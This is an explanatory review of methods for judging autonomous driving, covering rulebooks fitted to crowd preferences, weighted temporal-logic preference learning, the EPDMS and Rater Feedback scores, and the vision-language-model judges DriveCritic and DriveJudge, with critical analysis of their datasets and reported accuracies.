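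The dataset covers only a small part of driving. The weather is always sunny, there are two simple maps, and there are no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users do not react to the ego vehicle. The drives most often broke the rules on clearance to vehicles and lane keeping, so the results mainly concern how people weigh those two against each other. The dataset does not test most of the rules in the German rule sets.

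The videos also did not always show annotators clearly whether a collision had happened, and Helou and colleagues note that people find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. A smaller survey, in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), showed 21 participants the same simplified view from above that the ranking system was derived from. This prevents people from basing their choice on something the system cannot detect, but it probably makes speed and comfort even harder to judge.

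### Accuracy where annotators disagree

Some pairs were much harder to judge than others. Helou and colleagues measured the agreement on a pair as

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of annotators who preferred each drive. If 24 annotators split 18 to 6, the agreement is 0.5. The second column of the table follows from this formula, and the last two show how often each method matched the crowd's answer.

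| Agreement | Annotators in the majority | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

Both methods get worse as annotators disagree more, and on the most contested pairs they do little better than chance. The second column shows the rough range in which a typical annotator would score. The random forest is within or just above that range in every row. The rulebook does about as well as a typical annotator on the contested pairs, but falls below the range on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

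Human disagreement therefore explains only part of the rulebook's errors. The rulebook's choice differed from the majority's on about 100 of the 763 pairs in the last row, roughly a quarter of all its errors. At least nine out of ten annotators agreed on each of these pairs, so the rulebook is probably wrong about them.

Errors in the first row mean much less, because annotators had to pick one of the two videos even if they thought both drives were equally good. *DriveJudge* (2026), which uses vision-language models to evaluate driving, argues that forcing this choice adds noise, and so removes ambiguous pairs from another preference dataset. Letting annotators answer "equally good" would avoid the problem. With existing data, an evaluator can at least report accuracy separately for each level of agreement.

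### What the rulebook got wrong

Helou and colleagues examined individual pairs to find out why the rulebook's rankings differed from the annotators'. In one pair, the car either stays in its lane and passes fairly close to a pedestrian who is off the road, or changes lane to keep its distance. The rulebook ranked the lane change higher because staying in the lane broke the clearance rule. All 14 annotators preferred staying in the lane. They apparently saw no problem with the distance, which suggests that the clearance threshold was too strict.

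Another pair of drives showed a problem with the clearance rule for pedestrians on the road. The required distance grew with the car's speed, but apparently not by enough. The rule scored the slower drive worse than a much faster one, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slower drive. As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the required clearance is 1 m plus T times the speed. One car passes a pedestrian at 2 m/s with a clearance of 0.8 m, and another passes at 10 m/s with a clearance of 1.7 m.

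| | Slow car is too close by | Fast car is too close by | Worse drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.1 s | 0.4 m | 0.3 m | slow |
| T = 0.2 s | 0.6 m | 1.3 m | fast |

Both cars are too close under both versions of the rule, so the difference appears only when the rule is used to rank the drives, not when it is used to check for violations.

The rulebook had no rule about giving way to pedestrians at crosswalks. Helou and colleagues illustrate this with a pair in which a pedestrian is crossing. Only 13 of 20 annotators agreed on that pair, so it is weak evidence by itself, but few people would dispute the duty to give way. Helou and colleagues also concluded that the rulebook needed rules about comfort.

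The last of these failures comes from the strict order of priority. In the first drive, the car passes far too close to a vehicle on its right. In the second, it crosses slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the first drive higher because keeping to the correct side takes priority over clearance on the right, but all 14 annotators preferred the second. Strict priority caused the same problem in the van episode.

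Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-priority rule if the violation is below a threshold learned from data. This would fix the example, but tiny differences near the threshold would still decide the result, as they do with the steps that Halder and colleagues use.

### Learned models and collisions with pedestrians

The random forest matched the crowd more often than the rulebook did, but it made at least one mistake that the rulebook can't make. In one pair, the car hits a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable, and the rulebook agreed with them. The random forest and logistic regression both preferred hitting the pedestrian. (The five annotators who chose the same may not have noticed the collision, given the quality of the videos.)

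Helou and colleagues say the rulebook is arguably better than the random forest in this respect, because its order guarantees that avoiding a collision with a pedestrian comes first. A learned model does not guarantee this, and logistic regression allows the same trade-offs as any other weighted score.

They give only this one example and do not report how often the learned models made such choices. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem even if it were common. Suppose 30 of the 1,682 pairs involved a choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle. A model that got all 30 wrong would lose only 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, less than half of the random forest's lead over the rulebook. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy on collisions separately.

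Training could also give more weight to pairs with collisions, although about 14% of the pairs already contained one. Another possibility is to combine a strict hierarchy with a more flexible model, which Helou and colleagues leave to future work. For example, a strict order could decide every pair with a collision, and a learned model could decide the rest.

The rulebook's rankings are also easier to explain than a random forest's. It rated the drive that hit the vehicle as better because the other drive broke the most important rule, and anyone who disagrees can see which priority to dispute. A random forest's answer comes from a vote among many trees, which is much harder to check.

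### The ScenicRules re-analysis

In 2026, Chang and colleagues tested their own rulebook on the same pairs. Before any fitting, it matched the crowd's preference on 80.9% of them, compared with 78.4% for the earlier rulebook and its decision tree. The uncertainties of the two figures overlap, so the newer rulebook may not be better.

They describe their rulebook as independent of the dataset. They did not fit this version to the data, but they took some of their rules from Helou and colleagues, who had already published the failures of their own rulebook. The two papers also share an author. A new set of human judgements would be a fairer test.

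Neither comparison tested comfort. Helou and colleagues' 14 rules do not include it, and Chang and colleagues left out their comfort and progress rules because of the dataset's limitations. Chang and colleagues argue that including these rules would not have lowered the accuracy, since both have the lowest priority and could affect only pairs that the other rules leave undecided. That may be right, but it doesn't show that people agree with ranking comfort and progress last. We therefore can't infer from the 80.9% whether passengers would accept a rougher ride for slightly more clearance.

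Chang and colleagues then fitted the rules' thresholds to the data. Starting with the most important rule, their program tries several values for its threshold, keeps the one that best matches the crowd's preferences and moves on to the next rule. On pairs not used for fitting, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, to 81.8%. Badly chosen thresholds therefore seem to explain few of the remaining errors, at least among the values tried.

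### Alternative definitions of the rules

Chang and colleagues also changed the definitions of some rules, one at a time. The table shows the effect on all 1,682 pairs. The last column counts the pairs for which a different rule decided the verdict.

| Definition | Agreement with the crowd | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance: add up the violations instead of using the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
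| Clearance: use the car's heading, not its future path, to sort vehicles into front, left and right | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side: check only the car's centre, not its whole outline | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

Whether a clearance rule uses the largest violation or the sum of all violations made almost no difference here. The choice could matter on longer drives, as in the earlier example of a row of parked vehicles.

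Checking only the car's centre made the rulebook less accurate. The drop in accuracy implies that roughly three-quarters of the 69 changed verdicts went from right to wrong. This version allows nearly half of the car's width to be on the wrong side of the road without counting a violation. People evidently care about such crossings, even though all 14 annotators forgave a minor one in the earlier example. A good tolerance is therefore probably between zero and half the car's width.

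Using the car's heading changed only 23 verdicts, but it changed the deciding rule for 251 pairs (15%). A rulebook can thus agree with people for the wrong reason. This matters to a developer who uses the deciding rule to find out what to fix, though not for a ranking. The dataset contains people's choices but not their reasons, so it can't show which version explains the verdicts better. Helou and colleagues recommend that annotators in future studies comment on each choice, which would help with this.

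### Priorities fitted to each scenario

In the re-analysis, agreement with the crowd was highest when each scenario had its own order of priority. Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical rules at the top and let a program rearrange the other four groups. The program repeatedly swaps whichever two groups would most increase agreement, and stops when no swap helps. Agreement reached 85.08% when the program could swap only neighbouring groups and 85.97% when it could swap any two. Trying every possible order also gave 85.97%.

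These figures appear to come from the same data that the program used for fitting. The published algorithm takes one set of labelled pairs, chooses the order that agrees best with it and reports that agreement. Chang and colleagues describe keeping separate pairs to test the thresholds, but nothing similar for the priorities. The 86% therefore shows how well the orders fit known answers, not how well they would predict new ones.

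Luck alone could produce a gain of this size. The dataset has about 18 pairs per scenario. If another order reversed the verdict on 6 of them, and each order were equally likely to agree with the crowd on each of the 6, the new order would do better in about a third of scenarios. Switching to it only in those scenarios would raise the average accuracy by about 5 percentage points, the whole gain that Chang and colleagues report. The default order is probably right on more than half of such pairs, which would make the gain from luck smaller, but the program chose from 24 orders instead of 2, which would make it larger.

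The result is more useful as an upper limit on agreement. Even with the best order for each scenario, chosen with hindsight, the rulebook disagreed with the crowd on about 14% of the pairs. Rearranging these four groups cannot fix those disagreements, so they must have other causes, such as the rule definitions, the order within the groups, missing rules or noise in the human judgements.

Chang and colleagues describe one scenario in which the fitted order makes sense. Several pedestrians walk close to the ego vehicle. Under the default rulebook, an evasive manoeuvre such as a lane change ranks higher than staying on course, because clearance has priority over predictability. Most annotators preferred the car to stay on course because the pedestrians had caused the lack of clearance. The fitted order therefore ranks predictability above clearance.

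The fitted order gives the right answer here for the wrong reason, as Chang and colleagues partly acknowledge when they suggest distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause. If the car had driven too close to the pedestrians, people would probably have wanted it to move away, and the fitted order would give the wrong answer. An exception in the clearance rule, like the German one for cut-ins, would be better. For pedestrians the exception would have to be narrow, because a driver who sees someone approaching and has time to make room should usually do so.

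### Learning weights from preferences

The methods described so far keep a rulebook's structure and adjust its thresholds or priorities. Another method is to put adjustable weights inside an STL formula and learn them from people's choices. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* to adapt a car's driving style to one person without letting it break traffic rules.

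They use *weighted STL*, which computes robustness as usual but multiplies each part by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum:

r(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = min( w₁ r(φ₁), w₂ r(φ₂) )

"Always" and "eventually" have a separate weight for each sample in their interval, so the formula can give clearance more weight at one moment than at another.

Suppose a rule requires a car to stay below the speed limit and keep a minimum gap. The table gives invented margins for three drives, rescaled so they can be compared.

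| Drive | Speed margin | Gap margin | Robustness, both weights 1 | Robustness, gap weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

With equal weights, drive B is best. Lowering the weight of the gap makes drive A best, because the gap then determines the minimum and A has the larger gap. So for drives that keep the rules, a smaller weight makes a part of the formula more important, though someone reading a learned formula can easily assume the opposite.

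Drive C breaks the speed limit, so it ranks last under any positive weights. A positive weight never changes the sign of a margin, so a drive that breaks the formula always scores below one that satisfies it.

The program looks for weights that give the preferred drive a higher robustness than the other drive in every pair. If no weights achieve this, it looks for those that get the most pairs right. Karagulle and colleagues prove that searching weights between 0 and 1 is enough. Their simplest method tries 1,000 random combinations and keeps the best. A more elaborate method improves the weights step by step, but it was much slower and no more accurate.

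Formulas that require a full stop need special treatment because the margin for "the speed is exactly zero" can never be positive. Every lawful drive would therefore have a robustness of zero, and the weights would have no effect. Karagulle and colleagues replace this condition with a signal that is +∞ when the car is standing still and −∞ when it is moving. The other parts of the formula then determine how lawful drives rank.

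Tests of the method used two simulated scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian on a crosswalk, with eight participants in each. All the drives obeyed the rule but differed in how, for example in where the car stopped. Each participant compared 50 pairs of drives. The program learned from 35 of them and predicted the participant's preferences in the other 15, with ten random splits per participant. The table compares weighted STL with two standard ways of learning preferences.

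| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 76.7% | 88.7% |

The differences are small, and with eight participants they may not mean much. For the stop sign, participants answered the same questions twice, and all the methods did worse on people who often changed their minds.

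Weighted STL did much better than the other two methods at choosing lawful drives over unlawful ones when all three had learned only from lawful drives. The test used the stop-sign scenario and one participant's preferences. In 100 new pairs of one lawful and one unlawful drive, weighted STL always chose the lawful drive, while the Bradley–Terry model chose it 40% of the time and the support vector machine 31%. After training on 50 more pairs that each included an unlawful drive, the Bradley–Terry model reached 87% and the support vector machine 100%.

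The perfect result for weighted STL would be the same for any participant, because positive weights guarantee that a drive that satisfies the formula ranks above one that violates it, even if the formula is badly written. This guarantee has the same drawback as a strict order of priority. No choice of weights can represent someone who prefers a tiny violation to a lawful but worse drive, as all 14 annotators did in the wrong-side-of-the-road example. Karagulle and colleagues want the guarantee for stop signs, since some drivers prefer an illegal rolling stop. But an evaluator who wants to match human judgement should use the method only for rules that people would never want a car to break.

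Participants found fifty comparisons tiring, so Karagulle and colleagues plan to have the program choose the most informative questions. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) continues this work and applies it to robotics and Formula 1.

### Learning rules from recorded driving

Specifications can also come from recordings of how people drive, without anyone comparing drives. Helou and colleagues point out that recordings are more realistic than simulated pairs of drives but contain few rare or dangerous situations, and they suggest using both.

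The simplest approach is to write a formula with an unspecified threshold and find the strictest value that all recorded drives satisfy. *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* (Sohani, Oh and Wang, 2019) did this with 556 drives through an intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan. For the formula "the speed is always below v", the result was 25.5 m/s, about 60% above the posted limit of 15.6 m/s, because the fastest driver determines the threshold.

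This suited their purpose of describing what human drivers might do, but it would make a poor standard for good driving. An evaluator could instead choose a threshold that, say, 95% of drivers satisfy. The chosen percentage would then partly determine how many drivers count as violators, as it did in the Chinese study of driving on lane lines.

Xiong and colleagues learn the structure of the rules as well as the thresholds. Their program starts with 63 predicates that describe the situation, such as "approaching a stop sign", and 20 that describe the planned motion, such as "comfortable". It can put "always" or "eventually" in front of each predicate, negate it and join it to others with "and" or "or". During training it blends these options and shifts weight towards those that give human drivers high scores. It then keeps the option with the most weight for each choice and simplifies the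 result into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

The recordings contain only good examples, so the program could give every human driver a perfect score with a trivial rule that is always true, such as "the car is in its lane or it is not". To prevent this, the program favours "and" over "or" and also tightens thresholds, as described earlier. In a test on car-following scenes, every rule it learned was trivial if either correction was missing, and none was trivial when both were applied at the chosen strength.

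One of the learned rules is

¬(within speed limit) → F(overtaking)

which allows a car to exceed the speed limit only if it overtakes. The program learned this because human drivers do it, whether or not the law allows it. In scenes where people rarely overtook, the exception sometimes disappeared, leaving a plain speed limit.

Xiong and colleagues used the learned rules to choose among 15 candidate plans in the nuPlan simulator. They compared the results with those from expert-written rules and from a neural network that scores plans. The table shows nuPlan's score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

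| Plans chosen by | Other vehicles follow recordings | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Expert rules | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The learned rules did slightly better than the expert rules overall, but not in every kind of scene. Near vulnerable road users, they scored 0.93 against the expert rules' 0.87 when other vehicles followed recordings, but 0.87 against 0.89 when other vehicles reacted. The program can only combine the predicates it is given, so it could not have produced a missing crosswalk rule without a predicate for crosswalks.

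The nuPlan score is itself a combination of rules, so the experiment shows that rules learned from human driving perform well when judged by another set of rules. It does not show that people prefer the resulting drives. Applying the learned rules to the pairs from the Reasonable Crowd study would test that more directly.

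## Where fixed rules misjudge reasonable driving

Another way to test a set of rules is to apply it to good drivers, who should get nearly full marks. Song and colleagues did this for EPDMS, NAVSIM's weighted score, using the benchmark's recordings of trained human drivers. The drivers averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes.

The table gives the average for each part of the score. The last column uses these averages to estimate how much each part lowered the total score on the test scenes.

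| Part | Training scenes | Test scenes | Points lost, test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego progress | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Lane keeping | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Extended comfort | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| History comfort | 0.98 | 0.98 | under 0.01 |
| Collisions, drivable area, direction, time to collision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Song and colleagues concentrated on progress and lane keeping because these have the lowest averages. They set extended comfort aside because it is hard to judge from pictures. The drivers failed the traffic light check in only about 3% of the test scenes, but they lost more points on it than on lane keeping because a single failure sets the whole score to zero.

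These scores must have been computed without NAVSIM's filter for human violations, which would count a driver's lane-keeping failure as a pass. Even with the filter on, a planner that goes around an obstacle loses the lane-keeping marks if the recorded driver waited behind it.

### Moving over and slowing down

In one of two typical cases that Song and colleagues found among the low-scoring scenes, the driver moves over to pass a stopped vehicle or to keep some distance from it. The lane-keeping check does not account for the reason, so the driver fails it if the maneuver takes too long.

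In the second case, the driver goes slowly out of caution. The ego progress score drops when the driver covers less distance than the reference planner, whatever the reason. Suppose a driver covers 20 m in 4 s because a child is standing at the kerb, and the reference planner covers 32 m. The driver's progress score is 0.63, and the total is 0.88 even if every other score is perfect.

To test how often EPDMS gets such cases wrong, they paired each human drive with an alternative path from a large fixed list. The test set has 1,166 pairs of two kinds:

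- In 663 pairs, one path fails lane keeping and the other makes less progress. Usually the human is the one who leaves the lane, but some pairs are the other way round, so that "always choose the path that leaves the lane" is not a winning rule.
- In 503 pairs, the human makes clearly less progress and the two paths are otherwise perfect.

An annotator then chose the better path in each pair, preferring the human's in 91.7% of the first kind and 60.4% of the second.

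Song and colleagues also trained a judge, DriveCritic, from a small vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. It receives three camera images, a map showing both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the two paths' scores for progress and lane keeping. They trained it first on 1,100 examples with reasoning written by GPT-5, then by trial and error, with a reward for each correct choice. The table shows how often each method agreed with the annotator. The last row is calculated from the annotator's choices.

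| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| The same VLM before training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3, no special training | 53.3% |
| GPT-5, no special training | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the human's path | 78.2% |

### How much the test shows

EPDMS did worse than chance because Song and colleagues picked pairs on which they expected it to fail. In the 503 progress-only pairs, EPDMS always scores the faster path higher, so its result of 199 out of 503 (39.6%) reflects only how often the annotator preferred the faster path to the slower human one. In the other 663 pairs, passing lane keeping is worth as much as 0.4 of the progress score, and the paths had to differ in progress by only 0.2, so lane keeping could outweigh progress. The 41.4% therefore doesn't measure how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary traffic.

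DriveCritic's 76.0% is also less impressive next to the rule in the last row. The model could not apply that rule directly, because its input does not identify which path is the human's. But for all the training pairs of the first kind, Song and colleagues assumed that the human's path was better instead of asking anyone. The model may partly have learned to recognise human driving, which would be of little use for comparing two planners.

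The labels are another weak point. The paper's main author annotated the whole test set and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters. In the Reasonable Crowd study, a typical annotator matched the crowd's answer 84% of the time, so a second annotator might not have agreed with the main author much more often than DriveCritic did.

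Song and colleagues had GPT-5 label the progress-only training pairs, using instructions based on the annotator's written guideline. With these instructions, GPT-5 was right on 82% of the progress-only test pairs. Its 55.2% in the table covers both kinds of pair, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of what the annotator knew about caution could be put into words.

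### Letting a model choose the rules

DriveCritic only says which of two paths is better. *DriveJudge*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA that shares two authors with DriveCritic, describes a judge that scores single drives and keeps the rules. A VLM looks at four frames of the scene, each with a camera image and a map, and marks each of seven rules as "useful" or "questionable". The rules cover collisions, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. Ordinary code then computes the score from the useful ones:

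score = Π (g · s + 1 − g) × Σ (g · w · s) / Σ (g · w)

Here s is a rule's result, w is its weight, and g is 1 if the rule is useful and 0 if not. The product covers the first three rules, and the sums cover the other four. A rule with g = 0 drops out of the calculation.

In the van episode, the plan that goes round the van fails lane keeping and gets full marks on everything else. If comfort has a weight of 2, this plan scores 12/14 = 0.86 with all the rules, and the waiting plan, which makes half the progress, scores 0.82. If the VLM marks lane keeping as questionable, the scores become 12/12 = 1 and 0.79, so going round leads by 0.21 instead of 0.04.

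To train and test the system, its developers searched a large collection of driving clips for segments where human drivers scored low under the rules. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in context and briefly explained why. This produced 33,577 labelled 2 s windows, of which the annotators found only 15.3% unreasonable. They approved of one driver who crossed a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck, much like the car in the van episode. They judged another unreasonable for staying in the oncoming lane too long.

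The training labels come from these answers. A rule is labeled questionable for a scene if it gave a low score to a reasonable drive, and useful otherwise. Even when the code used these labels instead of the VLM's choices, the resulting score matched the annotators on only 93.8% of the windows. The other windows presumably include failures that none of the seven rules detects. For example, the seven rules leave out EPDMS's traffic-light check. One of the printed examples of unreasonable driving is a car going straight through a red light, and if it did nothing else wrong, it would get full marks whichever rules the VLM chose.

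### Scores without a threshold

AUC compares the score with the annotators' yes-or-no answers. It is the area under a curve that covers all thresholds for calling a drive reasonable, so the result does not depend on choosing a single threshold. It equals the probability, given here in per cent, that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half.

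Suppose three reasonable drives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unreasonable ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The reasonable drive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83 out of 100. Random scores give about 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100.

The DriveJudge test set has 1,083 windows, of which 23.3% are unreasonable:

| Method | Accuracy, threshold 0.7 | Accuracy, threshold 0.9 | AUC |
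|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every drive reasonable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 50.0 |
| EPDMS | 66.9% | 44.0% | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring directly | 65.7% | 65.3% | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.4, scoring directly | 76.7% | 72.5% | 48.6 |
| DriveJudge | 80.9% | 84.0% | 78.9 |

Accuracy can mislead. At the lower threshold, GPT-5.4 is more accurate than EPDMS but no more accurate than approving every drive, and its AUC is slightly below chance. Both general models are newer than those in the DriveCritic test, so using a more recent model did not by itself solve the problem, though stronger models have come out since.

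The same selection affects EPDMS's 57.7, because the windows come from segments where the rules had already flagged a human driver. A random sample of traffic would probably contain many easier cases. The comparison shows that DriveJudge is much better at identifying the rules' false alarms, but not how the two compare on everyday driving.

### Neither part is enough alone

The developers also tested combinations of the system's components in a smaller version of the model to see which ones mattered. The table shows the AUC for each combination.

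| Method | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All rules always apply (EPDMS) | 57.7 | – |
| VLM gives the score itself | 50.1 | 68.7 |
| VLM chooses the rules, code computes the score | 56.1 | 78.0 |
| Image classifier gives the score itself | – | 58.4 |
| Image classifier chooses the rules, code computes the score | – | 55.1 |

The rules alone cannot distinguish a justified move out of the lane from a careless one. A vision-language model (VLM) alone can take the context into account but is poor at measuring. In one example, it missed a lane-keeping violation that the code caught during a left turn. Combining the rules with the VLM beat the VLM alone by about 9 points after training, but without training, letting the VLM choose the rules was no better than always applying all of them.

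The experiment did not compare the VLM with a few handwritten exceptions to the formal rules, such as ignoring lane keeping while the car passes a stopped vehicle. If those exceptions recovered most of the gain, an evaluator wouldn't need a VLM to choose the rules.

### What happened to the preference pairs

DriveJudge's developers also tested it on 862 of DriveCritic's 1,166 pairs, after removing those they considered ambiguous. DriveJudge matched the labels on 82.8% of the remaining pairs, DriveCritic on 76.3% and EPDMS on 56.5%.

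The two papers differ on who labelled the test set. According to Song and colleagues, one author labelled all of it, and GPT-5 labelled only some of the training pairs. *DriveJudge* says that GPT-4 annotated the test set and humans verified the labels. If a language model did propose the labels, a VLM's agreement with them is partly agreement between two models.

The removal of ambiguous pairs is also odd, because the labels favoured the human in all 304 pairs removed. One of the other methods in the comparison chooses the path closer to the human's, so it always picks the human's own path. It was right on 70.5% of the 862 remaining pairs, which means that the labels favoured the human in 608 of them. In the full set, they favoured the human in 608 pairs of the first kind and 304 progress-only pairs, or 912 in all. Removing 304 pairs therefore lowered the number of human wins by 304.

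The simplest explanation is that the filter removed exactly the 304 progress-only pairs in which the annotator had preferred the slower human. EPDMS was right on about 483 pairs before the filtering and 487 after, as one would expect if it had misjudged nearly all the removed pairs. This explanation is an inference from published totals, and the paper describes a manual selection. If it is correct, the filtered test contains no progress-only pair in which driving more slowly was the right choice, so the 82.8% is weak evidence that DriveJudge recognises justified caution.

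### The cost of using a model as judge

A VLM judge can change its answer for irrelevant reasons. When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths, DriveCritic picked the same path as before in only 81.8% of pairs. Its accuracy was about 76% in both orders, so accuracy alone does not reveal this inconsistency. DriveCritic was therefore right both times on about 67% of the pairs, wrong both times on 15%, and changed its choice on the remaining 18%. An evaluator could ask in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, which would double the computation.

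Judges of this kind also get facts wrong. In an example from *DriveJudge*, DriveCritic's explanation said that no vehicle was blocking the road ahead and that both paths kept to their lane. Both claims were false, and DriveCritic chose the wrong path. The example comes from a paper on a competing system, whose developers had a reason to look for such errors, but Song and colleagues report the same weakness in DriveCritic, their own system. They add that it does not use information over time, so it can misjudge a scene in which the traffic light changes.

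DriveJudge reduces this risk by leaving the measuring to code, but its VLM can still switch off the wrong rule. The VLM is told that the collision rule always matters, but its training labels mark that rule as questionable wherever it gave a low score to a drive that annotators found reasonable. Most of those cases were probably false alarms, but a VLM that has learned to ignore them might also ignore a real collision. It would be safer not to let the VLM switch off the collision rule.

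The main drawback of using a VLM as the judge may be the loss of a fixed public standard. Unlike an STL formula's verdict, a VLM's depends on the model version and the wording of its instructions, so a drive that passed last year could fail after an update. Publishing and freezing the model would make the verdicts repeatable, but nobody could read the standard or debate it clause by clause. DriveJudge is better than DriveCritic in this respect because it lists the rules it switched off, and a reviewer can dispute that list.

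Such lists could also be used to improve the formulas. If the VLM keeps switching off lane keeping for stopped vehicles, someone could add that exception to the earlier lane-keeping formula:

G[0 s, 2 s] F[0 s, 2 s] (|offset| ≤ 0.5 ∨ at intersection ∨ passing a stopped vehicle)

The choice between the two scores has made little difference to planner rankings so far. DriveJudge's developers scored eight planners both ways on NAVSIM's test scenes. Every planner scored about 0.06 higher under DriveJudge, and only two planners, whose scores were almost equal, swapped places. A VLM judge therefore seems most useful for examining individual drives.

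### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Waymo researchers instead have people judge a few possible drives in each scene, then use a formula to compare the planner's output with those drives. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 4,021 recorded segments with rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road. They argue that scores like NAVSIM's are impractical for such scenes, because someone would have to annotate the position and future path of every bird. Those scores also heavily penalise leaving the road, which can be the right way to avoid an emergency.

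For each scene, a program generates up to 64 trajectories and narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. Raters choose three, at least one of which must be good, and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They may take off more if several faults occur together.

Song and colleagues had criticised this score for having no public rubric, which left the difference between a 7 and an 8 unclear. The published deductions partly address this criticism, but an 8 can still mean either one safety fault or a combination of needless braking and hesitation, which are quite different problems.

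The *Rater Feedback Score* then compares a planner's position after 3 s and 5 s with each of the three trajectories. Around each one is a *trust region*. At 11 m/s or more, it extends 1 m to either side and 4 m forwards and backwards after 3 s, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after 5 s. At lower speeds it shrinks, down to half that size. With s for the rater's score and e for the planner's error divided by the size of the region, in whichever direction this is larger, the planner gets

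s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

It gets the rater's full score inside the region, and the score falls quickly outside it. The result is the best value over the three trajectories, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4.

In the van episode, if raters gave 10 to the recorded drive starting at second 2, when the car was doing 8 m/s, the trust region after 3 s would extend 0.84 m to either side. The car is then passing the van with a gap of 0.8 m, so a plan that runs 0.82 m further to the right would scrape along the van and still get 10 at that check. A plan that gives the van 1.1 m more room than the recorded drive would get only 5. EPDMS handles context poorly, but its collision check would catch the first plan.

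The minimum score is also a problem, because a sensible plan that the raters did not include gets 4, the same as one that turns the wrong way. In the version described in *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, Waymo's page for a 2025 competition that used the score, the minimum applies only to plans outside every trust region. A plan that copies a trajectory raters gave 1 point therefore scores lower than a plan unlike any of the three rated trajectories.

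To validate the score, Xu and colleagues showed that it rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they added features that should help a planner, such as more cameras. This is reassuring, but comparing the formula's scores with human ratings of the planners' own trajectories would have been a more direct test. The method also needs human ratings for every scene, so it can't evaluate a drive through an unrated one. Its advantages are that the formula is public and gives the same result every time.

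### What people expect of a driver

All these methods assume that somebody knows what good driving is, but they ask different people different questions. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, a paper by authors from Waymo and three universities, try to sort out the question itself. They distinguish three kinds of expectation:

- *Empirical* expectations are about what drivers will do. For example, many will speed.
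- *Normative* expectations are about what drivers ought to do, such as driving at a safe speed, with the posted limit as a guide.
- *Furtherance* expectations are about what drivers could do to improve traffic for everyone. After a minor motorway collision, for instance, both drivers could leave at the next exit instead of stopping on the shoulder, where another car might hit them.

The concept of *Drivership* defines good driving as meeting society's shared normative expectations, as far as this is physically and technically possible. It covers behaviour that directly affects the risk of injury and behaviour that is merely considerate. A safe driver can meet the standard without being courteous, but courtesy cannot make up for dangerous driving. This resembles a rulebook that ranks safety above social conduct.

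When Song and colleagues expected trained drivers to get full marks, they treated what drivers do as what they ought to do. NAVSIM's filter makes the same assumption. DriveJudge's annotators judged human drives by what drivers ought to do, and they rejected about one in seven of those they saw. A score below 1 for human drivers therefore does not by itself indicate that the rules are wrong.

Driving norms also vary, so a lane change that counts as cutting someone off in one region may be normal and necessary in another. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also warn that judging a single manoeuvre can mislead, because what looks like poor driving may make sense as part of a longer sequence. DriveJudge's 2 s windows and NAVSIM's 4 s plans may both be too short to show that sequence.

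The paper offers concepts but no scoring formula, so nobody can yet check whether it would judge the van episode better than EPDMS. It proposes turning expectations into *reference models*, which simulate how a good driver would respond, and comparing vehicles with them. These models need checking too. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a study of two reference models from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. One generally reacted to hazards later than human drivers, and the other reacted earlier.

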